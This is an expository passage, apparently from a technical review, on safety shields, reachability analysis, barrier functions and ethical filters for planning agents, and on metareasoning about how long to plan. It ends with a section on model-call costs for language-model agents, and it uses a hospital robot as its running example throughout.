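One remedy is to permit a small risk at each step, but these risks add up over a trip. If the robot takes an additional 1 percent risk at each of 20 steps, it breaks the rule on 18 percent of trips. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that common shields of this kind therefore don't guarantee any limit on the total risk.

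They also prove that for every risk limit between 0 and 1, there is an MDP with five states in which no shield both keeps every agent safe and never interferes with an agent that is already safe. At zero risk, the strict shield does both. In the ward example, suppose the hospital sends the robot to the east or the west wing with equal probability. Each wing has a short cut that is certain to wake a patient, and the rule allows this on at most half of all shifts. A robot that takes the short cut in only one wing keeps the rule, but a robot that takes it in both wakes someone on every shift. When the robot is about to take the eastern short cut, the shield's decision cannot depend on what the robot would have done in the west. Blocking the move may interfere with a robot that keeps the rule, while permitting the short cut in both wings lets some robots break it.

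Heck and colleagues therefore offer several compromises. An optimistic shield adds up the extra risk the agent has taken so far and intervenes once the total exceeds the limit. It never interferes with a safe agent, but it can let an unsafe one exceed the limit. A pessimistic shield assumes the agent would have made the riskiest choices elsewhere, which is safe but blocks nearly as much as zero tolerance. A constructed shield starts from zero tolerance and goes through a record of the agent's past choices. It permits a choice if the riskiest behaviour the shield would then allow is still within the limit. In the two-wing example, it permits whichever short cut comes first in the record.

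In one test, a simulated delivery drone that ignored safety reached a forbidden state with probability 0.24. The researchers set the limit at 0.20.

| Shield | Probability of a forbidden state | Choices permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Zero tolerance | 0 | 21% |
| Limit on the added risk of each action | 0.24 | 100% |
| Constructed from a record | 0.20 | 66% |
| Constructed while the drone operates | 0.16 | 54% |
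| Constructed from a record, ignores the drone's past | 0.05 | 24% |

The last row shows how much memory improves the shield here, although a shield without memory did just as well in another benchmark. The constructed shields take longer to consult. On the largest model, with 87,000 states, the strict shield handled about 2,200 checks a second and the one constructed during operation about 900, including the time for the simulation. At the slower rate, the robot could make about 90 checks in its 0.1 seconds. All these shields need the lowest possible risk for every state, which took less than a second to compute.

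### Reachability analysis and barrier functions

Robots in the physical world have continuous positions and speeds, so a planner cannot list their states. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis computes the safe set for such systems. It starts from a margin $h(s)$, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative in states the robot must avoid. *CrossSafe* (2026) gives the equation for a system without chance, where $f(s,a)$ is the next state:

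$$V(s) = \min\Big\{ h(s),\; \max_a V(f(s,a)) \Big\}.$$

This resembles the Bellman equation, but it takes a minimum along the path instead of a sum. $V(s)$ is therefore the smallest margin a robot starting at $s$ will have if it acts as safely as possible, and the robot can stay safe if $V(s) \geq 0$.

Suppose the robot moves 2 metres per step, can shorten each step by at most 0.5 metres compared with the last, and has no room to steer. It will travel at least another $1.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 3$ metres before it stops. If a stretcher is 2.5 metres ahead, the current margin is 2.5 but $V$ is $-0.5$, so a collision is already unavoidable.

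Standard programs compute $V$ by dividing each state variable into a grid. With 100 points per variable, $d$ variables give $100^d$ grid points. The table assumes a computer updates a million points a second, and the calculation needs many passes.

| State variables | What they describe | Grid points | Time for one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The robot's position | $10^4$ | 0.01 seconds |
| 4 | Also its direction and speed | $10^8$ | 100 seconds |
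| 6 | Also a stretcher's position | $10^{12}$ | 12 days |
| 8 | Also the stretcher's direction and speed | $10^{16}$ | 317 years |

According to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), grid methods are practical only up to about five or six variables, and even small problems take seconds to minutes. Engineers therefore mostly use them offline. The paper also describes simplifying the problem by measuring the obstacle's position relative to the robot. If walls can be ignored, this removes two of the eight variables above and shortens one pass from 317 years to 12 days.

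A planner can also allow for disturbances by treating them as an opponent who always does the worst thing possible. *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (2025) describes this approach, which protects against any disturbance within the assumed limits but makes the safe set smaller, because the robot must be able to cope with the worst case everywhere.

A control barrier function replaces the grid with a formula. The designer looks for a function $B(s)$ that is negative in every forbidden state, and permits an action only if

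$$B(s') \geq (1-\alpha)\,B(s), \qquad 0 < \alpha \leq 1.$$

If $B$ is 5 metres now and $\alpha$ is 0.2, $B$ must be at least 4 metres after the next step. If $B$ starts non-negative and the robot obeys this condition at every step, $B$ never becomes negative. The check needs only one evaluation per possible next state, however many variables there are.

The hard part is finding a formula for which some action always meets the condition. If $B$ is the distance to the stretcher, it has the same value for a stationary robot as for one moving too fast to stop. The moving robot can then reach a state where no action passes the check. Subtracting the braking distance from $B$ solves this simple case, but a robot with many joints or several moving obstacles may have no obvious formula. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) notes that reachability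 analysis reduces this kind of myopia because it takes the horizon into account, but requires exponential computation. The two methods can be combined, since a reachability value is itself a candidate barrier function.

### Learning which states are safe

A neural network can estimate $V$ from simulated experience without computing it at every point on a grid. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and Thorup, 2026) reports accurate values on benchmark problems with up to 80 dimensions, where a grid with 100 points per dimension would have $10^{160}$ points. The learned filter also worked on tracks it had not been trained on and prevented collisions in real time on a physical model car.

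Other networks start from camera images. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) applies reachability analysis to a compressed representation of the robot's observations, so a designer can specify failures that are hard to describe with positions and speeds. The network estimates whether the robot is in a state from which it will fail even if it acts as well as possible. A filter changes the robot's intended action only if it would lead to such a state.

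A shield built on a grid or a list of states is as reliable as its model. A learned shield adds errors, which matter most near the edge of the safe set, where a small overestimate of safety makes the shield permit a dead end. The robot may also go near this edge often, because a reward-seeking planner will use any shortcut the shield permits, much as planners exploit errors in a learned model.

Testing can put a limit on this risk. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) uses one batch of data to enlarge the safe set and a separate batch to certify it. The second batch is needed because a set may fit the first by luck. If 300 independent test runs produce no violation, for example, one can be about 95 percent confident that the probability of a violation is below 1 percent. Getting below 0.01 percent with the same confidence would take about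 30,000 runs without a violation.

### Looking only a few steps ahead

If an agent has a simulator but no list of states, it can search a few steps ahead for a safe path each time it acts. Giacobbe and Kroening tried this in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021) on agents already trained to play Atari games. They wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 games, such as not letting a gun overheat. Every agent they tested violated 24 of these properties, and only 4 properties held for all agents.

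The shield searches $H$ steps ahead in the game's emulator and blocks an action if no safe path of that length starts with it. With 18 actions, a search 5 steps deep may have to try $18^5$, or about 1.9 million, paths. The shield usually tries far fewer, because it first simulates the agent's own choices and searches for alternatives only if those are unsafe. If it finds no safe path, it allows the agent's original choice.

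Looking 3 steps ahead was enough to fix every violation that an agent could avoid within the last 10 frames, but short lookahead could not fix violations caused by earlier mistakes. In bowling, for example, the ball misses the pins hundreds of frames after the throw. The DQN agent violated 26 of the 43 properties in every run, both with and without a five-step shield, and the IQN agent violated 21.

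Adding a learned estimate at the end of a search can help it account for violations beyond its last step. In *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023), a robot steps onto a conveyor belt that carries it into a vat of acid. A two-step search stops before the acid, so the robot repeats the mistake. A safety critic, a network that estimates future violations, can learn from earlier falls that the belt itself is dangerous.

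*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) tests a later version. Before each action, the agent simulates 512 futures of 15 steps in a learned model, and the critic covers the period up to step 30. The shield permits the action only if at least 99 percent of the futures are safe, which allows at most 5 violations. Otherwise, a backup policy trained only to avoid violations takes over. The check takes 7,680 simulated steps per decision, regardless of how many actions the game has.

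The agents trained for 10 million steps, and their violations were counted during training. The comparison includes an agent that learns from an adjustable penalty instead of a shield.

| Game | No protection | Adjustable penalty | Shield | Reduction with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 | 33% |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 | 92% |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 | 21% |
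| Kung Fu Master | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 | 97% |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 | 45% |

The shielded agents' best scores were also similar to or higher than those of the unprotected agents. However, each result comes from a single training run, and in Enduro an older unprotected agent had only 108,000 violations. Even the best result in the table includes more than 10,000 violations. The agent has to learn the model, the critic and the backup policy from scratch, so the shield offers few guarantees early in training.

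This shield also differs from a check against the set $K$ because it simulates what the agent's current policy would do next. It may therefore block a harmless action because the agent would handle the following steps badly. In the third cell of the corridor, it would even block turning back if the policy tended to turn round again.

The accuracy of the model is a bigger obstacle than the number of simulations. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the estimated probability of a violation is reliable to within $\epsilon$ over $n$ steps if each prediction is off by at most $\epsilon/n$. With their settings of $\epsilon = 0.09$ and $n = 30$, the model's next-state probabilities may be wrong by at most 0.3 percentage points at each step. They don't verify that the learned model meets this condition.

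### Filters and rewards for ethical behaviour

Most of these shields prevent crashes, and their designers can say exactly which states are forbidden. Ethical rules are harder to write down, so some researchers derive them from human behaviour. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wu and Lin, 2018) describes a method called ethics shaping. The agent gets a penalty for taking an action that people almost never take, if it is more likely than they are to take it. It gets a bonus for taking an action that nearly everyone would take, if it is less likely than they are to take it. The sizes of the penalty and bonus depend on how much the agent's probabilities differ from people's. The human data can come from people with other goals, because the method assumes that most people act ethically whatever they are doing.

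Wu and Lin tested ethics shaping in a room of 10 by 10 cells, where a robot had to fetch milk from the opposite corner. The room held 16 babies, five of them crying. The original reward did not depend on the babies, so all 48,620 shortest routes were equally good. With ethics shaping, the robot ran into fewer quiet babies and comforted more crying ones. It also comforted more than the simulated people did, because they walked at random and comforted only babies next to them, while the robot learned to plan a route past several.

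Each comparison with human behaviour covers one action, but the agent adds up the resulting bonuses and penalties over its whole path. It can therefore learn to avoid a dead end if the later penalty is large enough. It can also accept a violation that brings enough reward, whereas a shield would forbid it. The "human" data came from a program that followed the desired rules 95 percent of the time, so the experiment doesn't show whether real human behaviour reflects the rules as clearly.

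A designer can also provide examples of right and wrong choices. *Building Ethically Bounded AI* (Rossi and Mattei, 2018) describes a film recommender that learns from a parent's examples which films a child may watch. It learns one policy for the parent's limits and another from the child's ratings, and the designer sets how far the first overrides the second. A one-step filter is enough here because today's film does not restrict tomorrow's choice. In the corridor example, the same kind of filter would need examples of dead ends, but a nurse who watches the robot enter an empty corridor may not recognise the dead end.

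Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, separates deciding what the agent ought to do from computing how to do it. In her example, a robot carries a package across a narrow bridge. People may block its way, and others may fall into the water and drown unless the robot rescues them. The robot has a list of rules that connect facts to obligations, such as "if someone is in the water, rescue them" and "if someone is on the bridge, do not push them off". A ranking determines which obligation takes priority when the robot can't meet both. A shield can then enforce the ban on pushing, while a separately trained policy carries out rescues. At each step, the robot only has to compare the facts with its list and activate the right component.

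The rescue needs its own policy because checking the next state is a poor way to enforce a duty to act. Suppose someone will drown in ten steps and the robot needs six to reach them. The check lets the robot continue its delivery for four steps, then forces it to turn round. If a duty has no deadline, waiting one more step never makes it impossible to fulfil, so the check lets the robot wait forever.

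Dargasz's robot learns its rules from a moral judge, a person or group who tells it when it has missed an obligation. In the prototype, the judge was a program. Initial tests showed that the robot could learn the rules and act on them, but also revealed limitations. A robot that starts without the rule about rescue ignores a drowning person until the judge corrects it, so the hospital would want to train it in a simulator.

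### When the stored set is wrong

With a stored safe set, the robot needs very little computation per decision as long as the ward, the rules and the robot's situation match the ones the set was made for. The set has no margin for error at its edge. In the corridor, it permits the robot to leave at the last possible moment, so if the porters arrive one step early, the robot blocks the stretcher even though every check was correct. Computing the set as if stretchers arrived two steps early adds a margin, but the robot will then turn back more often than necessary.

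Other machines can also make the model wrong. Suppose a second robot waits at the nearest exit because its own shield classifies that spot as safe. The first robot's safe set was computed as if the exit were free, so each robot passes its own checks and together they block the stretcher. Rossi and Mattei warn that combining systems that each respect their ethical limits may not produce a system that respects them. A joint safe set would solve this, but two robots with 10,000 states each have 100 million joint states. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) presents a method that splits such problems into parts that exchange information and can be processed in parallel. The method works best if the parts affect each other in only a few places.

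If the hospital drops a rule, the old set is still safe but unnecessarily strict. If it adds one, the old set may contain new dead ends. Instead of starting from scratch, the planner can delete the newly forbidden states from the old set and repeat the backward calculation until no more states drop out. For the ward this takes seconds or minutes, unless the new rule requires extra memory. Until the calculation is finished, the robot has no reliable one-step check for the new rule.

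A learned filter is harder to update because individual states can't be deleted from a neural network. Wu and Lin suggest keeping only recent human actions for each situation, so that old norms gradually drop out of the data. The reward then adapts automatically, but the agent must relearn from the new reward, and rare situations may go a long time without new examples. In Dargasz's design, changing the priority between two duties only requires changing the list of rules, but adding a new kind of duty may require another shield or another trained policy.

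With a table, a robot in an unfamiliar state finds no entry and can stop. But a neural network outputs a number for any input, including a ward layout absent from its training data, and the number alone doesn't show whether the estimate is reliable. Certification on separate test data covers only conditions like those in the test, so if the hospital opens a new wing, the engineers have to collect data there before they can rely on the filter in that wing.

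## Deciding when to plan under a time limit

When the hospital robot has no stored answer for its situation, it has to plan on the spot while the ward keeps changing. A better plan is useless if people have filled the corridor it relies on by the time the robot finishes computing. The robot therefore also has to decide whether to plan at all, and for how long.

### The world moves while the robot computes

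Most planning methods assume that the agent's state stays the same until it acts. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) gives cases where this is false. A drone has to work against gravity while it computes. A Mars rover that plans for too long as a sandstorm approaches may be damaged before it decides what to do.

Engineers handle short computation delays by planning from a predicted state. Schramm, Fabre and colleagues (2025) tested such a planner on a four-legged robot in *Reference-Free Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control*. Each update takes 20 to 30 ms, during which the robot follows its old plan, so the planner estimates where the robot will be when the computation ends and plans from there. Similarly, in *Real-Time Kinodynamic Multi-Agent Motion Planning* (2026), each new plan for a fleet of robots starts from a state a fixed time ahead, and the planner must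 finish before the robots pass that state.

Planning can also slow down just when the robot needs a new plan quickly. *SBAMP* (2025) tested a simulated vehicle with a planner that grows a tree of possible routes. At 1 metre per second, the vehicle needed at least two new plans a second so that it never travelled more than 0.5 metres between updates. When the researchers shifted it sideways by up to 2.75 metres, the planner had to search a larger area and fell below that rate. To cover these delays, they used a simple rule that steers towards the last known waypoint and issues about 60 commands a second, however long the planner takes.

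Cserna, Ruml and Frank (2020) point out in *Planning Time to Think* that an agent can sometimes gain time to plan by acting more slowly. Suppose two corridors lead to the same junction, one in 3 seconds and the other in 5. An offline planner would always prefer the faster corridor. A robot that plans while moving may do better in the slower one, because it has two more seconds to decide where to go from the junction.

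### How fast current machines plan

Robots that must keep their balance have the least time to plan. The humanoid controller in *PredActor* (2026) must respond within 20 ms using the robot's onboard computer. Its median response time was 16.8 ms, and it met the limit in 593 of 600 calls. It uses a diffusion model, and cutting denoising from ten steps to two reduced the network's median time from 92 to 22 ms before any other optimisation.

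Automated cars usually have 100 to 200 ms to compute each plan. The highway planner in *Reliable and Real-Time Highway Trajectory Planning via Hybrid Learning-Optimization Frameworks* (2025) takes 54 ms on average and replans every 100 ms. In *MPCFormer* (2025), processing the traffic and the map takes 50 to 60 ms regardless of the planning horizon. Optimising the car's trajectory takes another 25 to 95 ms, depending on that horizon, and the total stays below the 200 ms limit.

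However, an average planning time near 100 ms does not guarantee ten safe decisions a second. The planner in *Efficient Hybrid Hard–Soft Signal Temporal Logic MPC for Driving under Multimodal Uncertainty* (2026), which follows driving rules written in a temporal logic, takes 111 ms on average. But one plan in twenty takes more than 360 ms, long enough for a car at 10 metres per second to travel 3.6 metres.

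Large models and self-checking make planning slower. The language-based driving planner in *RAD-LAD* (2026) makes 20 decisions a second, or 10 if it also writes out its reasoning. *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (2026) measured two models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Each took about 135 to 140 ms per plan on a data-centre processor, and 560 to 720 ms when it also adapted to a disturbance in the image. *CorrectionPlanner* (2026), which checks its driving plans for collisions and revises them, takes 360 ms without corrections, 430 ms at its best setting and up to 1,160 ms when it corrects most often.

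Training in advance can make the online part of planning very short. The trajectory generator in *DriveAnchor* (2026), which runs on thousands of automated vehicles, takes 2 ms per scene, excluding the time to process sensor data and choose among the generated trajectories.

We can use such measurements to estimate how many simulated steps fit into the hospital robot's 0.1 seconds. The legged-robot planner in *Recovery-Guided Model-Based Diffusion for Safety-Critical Legged Locomotion* needed 18.75 ms for 512 samples of 10 steps. If it used its usual two rounds of refinement, it simulated 10,240 steps in that time, which is equivalent to about 55,000 in 0.1 seconds. Schramm and colleagues mention an earlier controller that simulated 10,000 plans of 12 steps in under 20 ms on a graphics processor, equivalent to at least 600,000 steps in 0.1 seconds. The hospital robot's 100,000 evaluations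 fall between these two figures.

Even this range makes little difference to an exhaustive search of the ward. The slower machine can search 4 steps deep in 0.1 seconds and the faster one 5.

A simulated step may also cover little time. The legged robot's steps last 0.02 seconds, so its 10-step plan covers 0.2 seconds, or about 0.3 metres of running. To account for what comes later, the planner uses a network that estimates whether the robot could still avoid the obstacle after the plan ends. The researchers trained the network offline on runs of a slower controller that plans 50 steps ahead. In 50 simulated trials, the 10-step planner had no collisions, while an ordinary 50-step planner collided in 58 percent. The 10-step planner also discarded unsafe candidates in every round, so the network may not explain the whole difference.

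### The value of computation

In 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald introduced rational metareasoning, a theory of how an agent should choose its own computations. Its central quantity is the value of computation. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) gives their definition as the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of the computation. For an agent that will act straight after computing, one can write it as

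$$\mathrm{VOC} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a Q_{\text{after}}(a)\Big] - \max_a Q_{\text{before}}(a) - \text{cost of delay},$$

where $Q_{\text{before}}(a)$ and $Q_{\text{after}}(a)$ are the agent's estimates of the value of action $a$ before and after the computation. The agent should keep computing as long as some computation has a positive value, and then act.

Suppose the robot is bringing medicine to a patient. A familiar route is worth 6. A short cut is worth 10 if a fire door is open and 0 if it is closed, and both are equally likely. The short cut is therefore worth 5 on average, and without planning the robot takes the familiar route. With one second of computation, it can work out from the ward's schedule whether the door is open. It will then take the short cut half the time and the familiar route otherwise, for an average of

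$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 6 = 8.$$

Planning improves the decision by 2. If each second of delay costs 0.5, the value of computation is 1.5, so the robot should plan.

If the patient's condition is getting worse and each second of delay subtracts 3, the value of planning is $2 - 3 = -1$, and the robot should set off at once. It should also skip planning if the short cut is worth only 5 with the door open, because it would take the familiar route whatever it found out. Planning would then gain nothing and lose 0.5.

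### Why the exact value takes so much computation

These sums were easy because there was only one computation to consider. In general, the value of a computation depends on which computations the agent will do next and on their results. Lin models this as an MDP whose state combines the state of the world with the state of the planning program. At each step, the agent either runs the program a little longer or carries out the action the program currently recommends. If the hospital robot's planner runs for 2 million operations and the ward has 10,000 states, the combined MDP has 20 billion states.

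Lin proves that solving this larger problem takes at most polynomially longer than running the original planner. This is not much help to a robot with little time, because it may have to run the planner to the end, and so produce the plan, just to set up the larger problem. Deciding whether to plan also takes time, so the robot would have to decide how long to spend on that decision, and so on without end.

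In practice, agents use a myopic value of computation, which assumes that the next computation will be the last. According to *Learning to select computations* (2017), this is optimal if each computation improves the decision less than the one before, but otherwise the agent computes too little. Suppose the robot needs two seconds to work through the schedule, and stopping after one gives it nothing useful. The first second then has a myopic value of -0.5, so the robot sets off without planning, although planning for both seconds would have been worth $2 - 1 = 1$.

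Choosing computations roughly can be better than choosing them carefully. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that in the time an agent needs to find the best next computation, it could often carry out many ordinary ones, which together help more.

The same question comes up in Monte Carlo tree search, where the planner must choose which action to simulate next. UCT makes this choice with a formula from bandit problems, in which every trial earns a reward. A simulated rollout earns no reward, because only the action the agent finally takes counts. *Selecting Computations* (Hay et al., 2012) therefore classifies the choice of rollouts as a selection problem, a type that statisticians understand less well than bandits.

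### Learning when to plan

An agent can also learn from experience when planning is worthwhile. In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) trained a meta-policy that chooses how the agent makes its next decision. The meta-policy can call a reactive policy, which picks one action immediately, or a planner with a short, medium or long horizon.

In the study, a reactive step takes 1 unit of time. A plan of $k$ steps takes $\alpha k$ units to compute and $k$ to carry out, with $\alpha = 0.5$ unless stated otherwise. A 10-step plan therefore takes 15 units, so it saves time only if the agent would have needed more than 15 reactive steps to get as far.

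The five environments were a puzzle in which the agent pushes three boxes onto targets, a room where it needs a key to open a door, a robot arm reaching around obstacles, a maze, and movement through a continuous space with obstacles. Most had 20 tasks. The reactive policy had learned to imitate the planner on half of them and often did badly on the rest. It consisted of four neural networks, and their disagreement served as a measure of uncertainty. The meta-policy received this uncertainty, the distance to the goal and its own last choice, together with the same information from the three previous decisions, but it did not see the environment directly.

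The table gives the average time per episode, including planning, over 30 training runs with 300 test episodes each.

| Environment | Meta-policy | Always react | Always plan, short | Always plan, medium | Always plan, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushing | 24.3 | 133.0 | 306.1 | 44.7 | 59.8 |
| Key and door | 25.1 | 135.2 | 126.7 | 27.2 | 32.0 |
| Robot arm | 12.2 | 132.4 | 51.0 | 70.7 | 30.0 |
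| Maze | 19.3 | 56.2 | 89.6 | 37.8 | 24.5 |
| Continuous space | 39.6 | 140.8 | 41.2 | 45.4 | 46.9 |

Always reacting took between 3 and 11 times as long as the meta-policy. Compared with the best fixed planner, the meta-policy saved 59 percent of the time with the robot arm and 46 percent in box pushing, but only 8 percent in the room with the key and 4 percent in the continuous space. In tasks like the last two, a designer who already knows the right horizon would gain little from the meta-policy. But the best fixed horizon differed between environments, and a bad choice could add a lot of time. In box pushing, always making short plans took more than twice as long as never planning.

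Reactive actions made up 77 percent of the meta-policy's choices with the robot arm and 44 percent in box pushing. The rest of its choices in box pushing were long plans of 15 steps each, so the agent spent about 95 percent of its steps there following plans, if it carried each one out in full.

Removing the record of previous decisions from its inputs raised the average time over all five environments from 24.1 to 43.5, and removing the uncertainty measure raised it to 36.8. Most of both increases came from box pushing. Other inputs were less useful, and in box pushing the agent did slightly better without the distance to the goal.

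Labiosa and Hanna then varied the conditions:

- **Planning cost.** They set $\alpha$ to values from 0.1 to 5. As planning became more costly, the agent planned less often, but the proportions of short, medium and long plans stayed about the same. It had learned when to plan, but not to shorten its plans.
- **Reactive competence.** The share of reactive choices roughly followed the share of tasks that the reactive policy had trained on. When it had trained on all of them, the agent stopped planning.
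- **Randomness.** With a little noise in the effects of actions, reactive choices rose from about 45 to 70 percent and long plans fell from about 20 to 5 percent. With more noise, the agent made slightly more short and medium plans again, because the reactive policy still did badly on unfamiliar tasks.

The effect of randomness depends partly on the agent's design. The agent carried out each plan to the end without checking whether it still fitted the situation, so errors built up over long plans. Randomness would affect a receding-horizon planner less, but that planner would need to compute a new plan at every step.

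In another experiment on three of the environments, the reactive policy also learned from the plans the agent made during training. It improved until the agent stopped planning. The agent had planned most in unfamiliar situations, where the reactive policy most needed examples.

The planner always had a perfect model, and nothing in the environment changed while it computed, so delay lowered the agent's score but never made a plan out of date. The penalty for planning was proportional to depth, while the computation a search needs can grow exponentially with depth. Long plans may be much less worthwhile for a robot that has to spend the time a real search takes.

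### Planning now or learning for later

During training, the designer faces a related choice between using computing time to plan each step carefully and using it to gather more experience. Moerland, Deichler and colleagues studied this choice in *Think Neither Too Fast Nor Too Slow* using AlphaZero's algorithm, which trains a neural network on the results of its own searches. They fixed the total time for each of three tasks and varied the number of paths simulated before each real step.

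The best number of paths per step was 8 for balancing a pole, with a time limit of 500 seconds. It was 32 for getting a car up a hill by swinging back and forth (150 minutes) and for steering a car to a ball (270 minutes). In the steering task, the agent completed 750 episodes with 16 paths per step, 332 with 32 and 93 with 128. With 16 paths, the network soon became confident but chose worse actions, probably because the short searches produced unreliable training examples. With 128 paths, the network was still uncertain in many states when time ran out.

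The model was perfect, so compounding model error cannot explain why long searches did worse. They used up time in which the network could have learned something that also applied to other states. The exact numbers are less certain, since each result averages only three runs and the researchers did not tune the other settings separately for each amount of search.

### When an ethical decision justifies delay

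Labiosa and Hanna did not test ethical constraints. Their agents only had to reach a goal quickly, and the only consequence of a mistake was lost time. Box pushing comes closest to an ethical problem, because a box in the wrong corner can make the task impossible, and the meta-policy relied heavily on long plans there. But its uncertainty measure reflects how much the networks disagree, not how much harm an action could do. Four networks trained on the same examples may agree on an action that injures someone. For ethical decisions, the meta-policy would also need an estimate of the possible harm and a training objective that penalises it.

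The value of computation depends partly on how severe the possible harm is. Suppose a robot can take a safe detour worth 4 or a short cut that is worth 10 without an accident but has a 0.5 percent chance of causing one. A one-second check reduces the reward by 0.5 and shows for certain whether the accident would happen. With the check, the robot takes the detour only when the short cut would cause an accident, so its average reward is $0.995 \times 10 + 0.005 \times 4 = 9.97$ before subtracting 0.5 for the delay.

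| Accident | Loss | Short cut without a check | Gain from checking | Value of computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot bumps into an empty trolley | 10 | 9.95 | 0.02 | -0.48 |
| It injures a patient, who soon recovers | 100 | 9.50 | 0.47 | -0.03 |
| It injures a patient permanently | 1,000 | 5.00 | 4.97 | 4.47 |

The probability of an accident is the same in every row, but only the permanent injury justifies the delay. Harm and delay are measured here on the same scale. If the hospital instead forbids any avoidable risk of injury, the robot must do the check however long it takes, provided it can wait safely.

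An agent often can't pause safely to plan. If a patient has stopped breathing, every second of planning does harm. Pausing can also make the agent break a rule. In the corridor from the previous section, the robot could still back out from the third cell with three steps left. If it pauses there for one step to plan, it has two steps left for three moves and will block the stretcher, so it has to plan before it enters the corridor. A stored safe set can help by letting the robot look up whether it will still be in a safe state after the pause. If it won't be, it should first move somewhere it can wait.

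The number of people the robot considers also competes for its computing time. In a proposal from 2026, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, in *Bounded Morality*, call this moral breadth, and they call the number of steps an agent looks ahead moral depth. They measure breadth $b$ as the number of individuals or groups in the agent's model plus the number of connections through which they affect one another. With a horizon $H$ and a computing budget $B$, the agent must satisfy

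$$c_1 b + c_2 b H^p \le B,$$

where $c_1$, $c_2$ and $p \geq 1$ are constants. Suppose all three are 1, the budget is 100, and every patient can affect every other. Four patients have six connections, so $b = 10$ and the robot can look nine steps ahead. With six patients, $b$ is 21 and it can look three steps ahead. With ten patients, $b$ is 55 and the budget is too small for even one step.

Reducing computation by shortening the planning horizon or simplifying the model can lead to the wrong choice. Kanwal and colleagues describe a social network with two extremists, two moderates and one user who connects them. A moderator can sanction only the extremists or the connecting user as well. If the moderator looks two steps ahead, sanctioning all three seems better (-0.09 against -0.30). But resentment from sanctions fades slowly, and over an unlimited horizon sanctioning only the extremists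 is better (-0.63 against -0.96). The short-sighted moderator loses about 0.32, which Kanwal and colleagues call moral regret. A moderator with a long horizon loses the same amount if its model groups the connecting user with the extremists, because it must then treat all three alike.

The paper also describes ethical theories as ways of allocating limited computation. In this scheme, a utilitarian agent considers many people at moderate depth, a contractualist agent considers a few people's objections in depth, and a virtue-ethical agent relies on trained dispositions and needs no lookahead when it acts. The paper calls these mappings caricatures. A utilitarian could also object that the theory ranks outcomes but doesn't specify how to decide in a hurry, so a utilitarian robot may follow trained habits too.

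For the hospital, the proposal adds a reason to choose carefully whom the robot's model includes before extending its horizon. It doesn't provide a way to make that choice within 0.1 seconds, because it omits the time an agent needs to decide how to divide its budget. The formula also omits the growing number of plans to compare. With four patients, an exhaustive search nine steps ahead would compare almost 2 million action sequences.

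## Looking ahead in language-model agents

A language model that acts through software tools also has to choose how far to plan before it acts. It may need seconds to predict the result of one action, whereas the hospital robot can evaluate a path in a microsecond.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of language-model agents, distinguishes the agent, which picks the next action, from the harness, the software around it that runs the tools and keeps records. It also distinguishes a task's horizon, the number of steps it requires, from the model's context length, the amount of text it can read at once. A harness can fit a long task into a short context by summarising earlier steps. But if the summary leaves out a fact that a path-level constraint depends on, the agent can no longer tell whether it is meeting that constraint.

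### Counting model calls

Suppose the hospital uses a language-model agent to rebook appointments when a doctor falls ill. The agent can search calendars, change bookings and message patients, and one job takes $T = 10$ tool calls.

If a job needs ten tool calls, an agent that chooses them one at a time makes ten model calls. If the model writes a full plan first, the harness can run all ten tool calls after a single model call. When a tool call fails, the model writes a new plan for the remaining steps, so a job with $r$ failures takes $1 + r$ model calls.

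The model also rereads its instructions at every call. Suppose the instructions and tool descriptions take $P$ tokens, and each tool call with its result adds $c$ tokens to the record. Choosing one call at a time then means reading

$$TP + c\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

tokens in total. With $P = 5{,}000$ and $c = 300$, that is 63,500 tokens. A full plan takes 5,000 if nothing fails. If the model has to replan after the fourth and seventh tool calls, it reads 18,300.

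Simulating several futures takes far more calls. Suppose the model proposes $k$ actions in every state, predicts the result of each, continues to depth $d$ and then scores every complete path. One decision takes

$$\frac{k^d-1}{k-1} + \frac{k(k^d-1)}{k-1} + k^d$$

model calls for the proposals, predictions and scores. With 8 candidates and a depth of 3, that is $73 + 584 + 512 = 1{,}169$ calls. At two seconds each, one after another, the agent would think for 39 minutes before its first action. Tree search reduces this by simulating only some of the paths. Each simulation needs at most one new proposal, one new prediction and one score, so 16 simulations take at most 48 calls.

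| Approach | Model calls for the whole job |
|---|---|
| Full plan, two failures | 3 |
| One tool call at a time | 10 |
| Tree search, 16 simulations per decision | up to 480 |
| Exhaustive search, 8 candidates, 3 steps deep | 11,690 |

### Why reasoning in text is not a comparison of outcomes

Many agents write out their reasoning before each tool call. The rebooking agent might write that Friday has free slots and that patients prefer an early date, so it will move everyone to Friday. This is sensible, but the agent has not worked out what would happen if it chose Monday instead. To compare the two, it would have to predict the outcome of each choice, score both outcomes on the same scale and use the scores to choose its first action. A model can do this in its written reasoning, but the step-by-step procedure doesn't require it.

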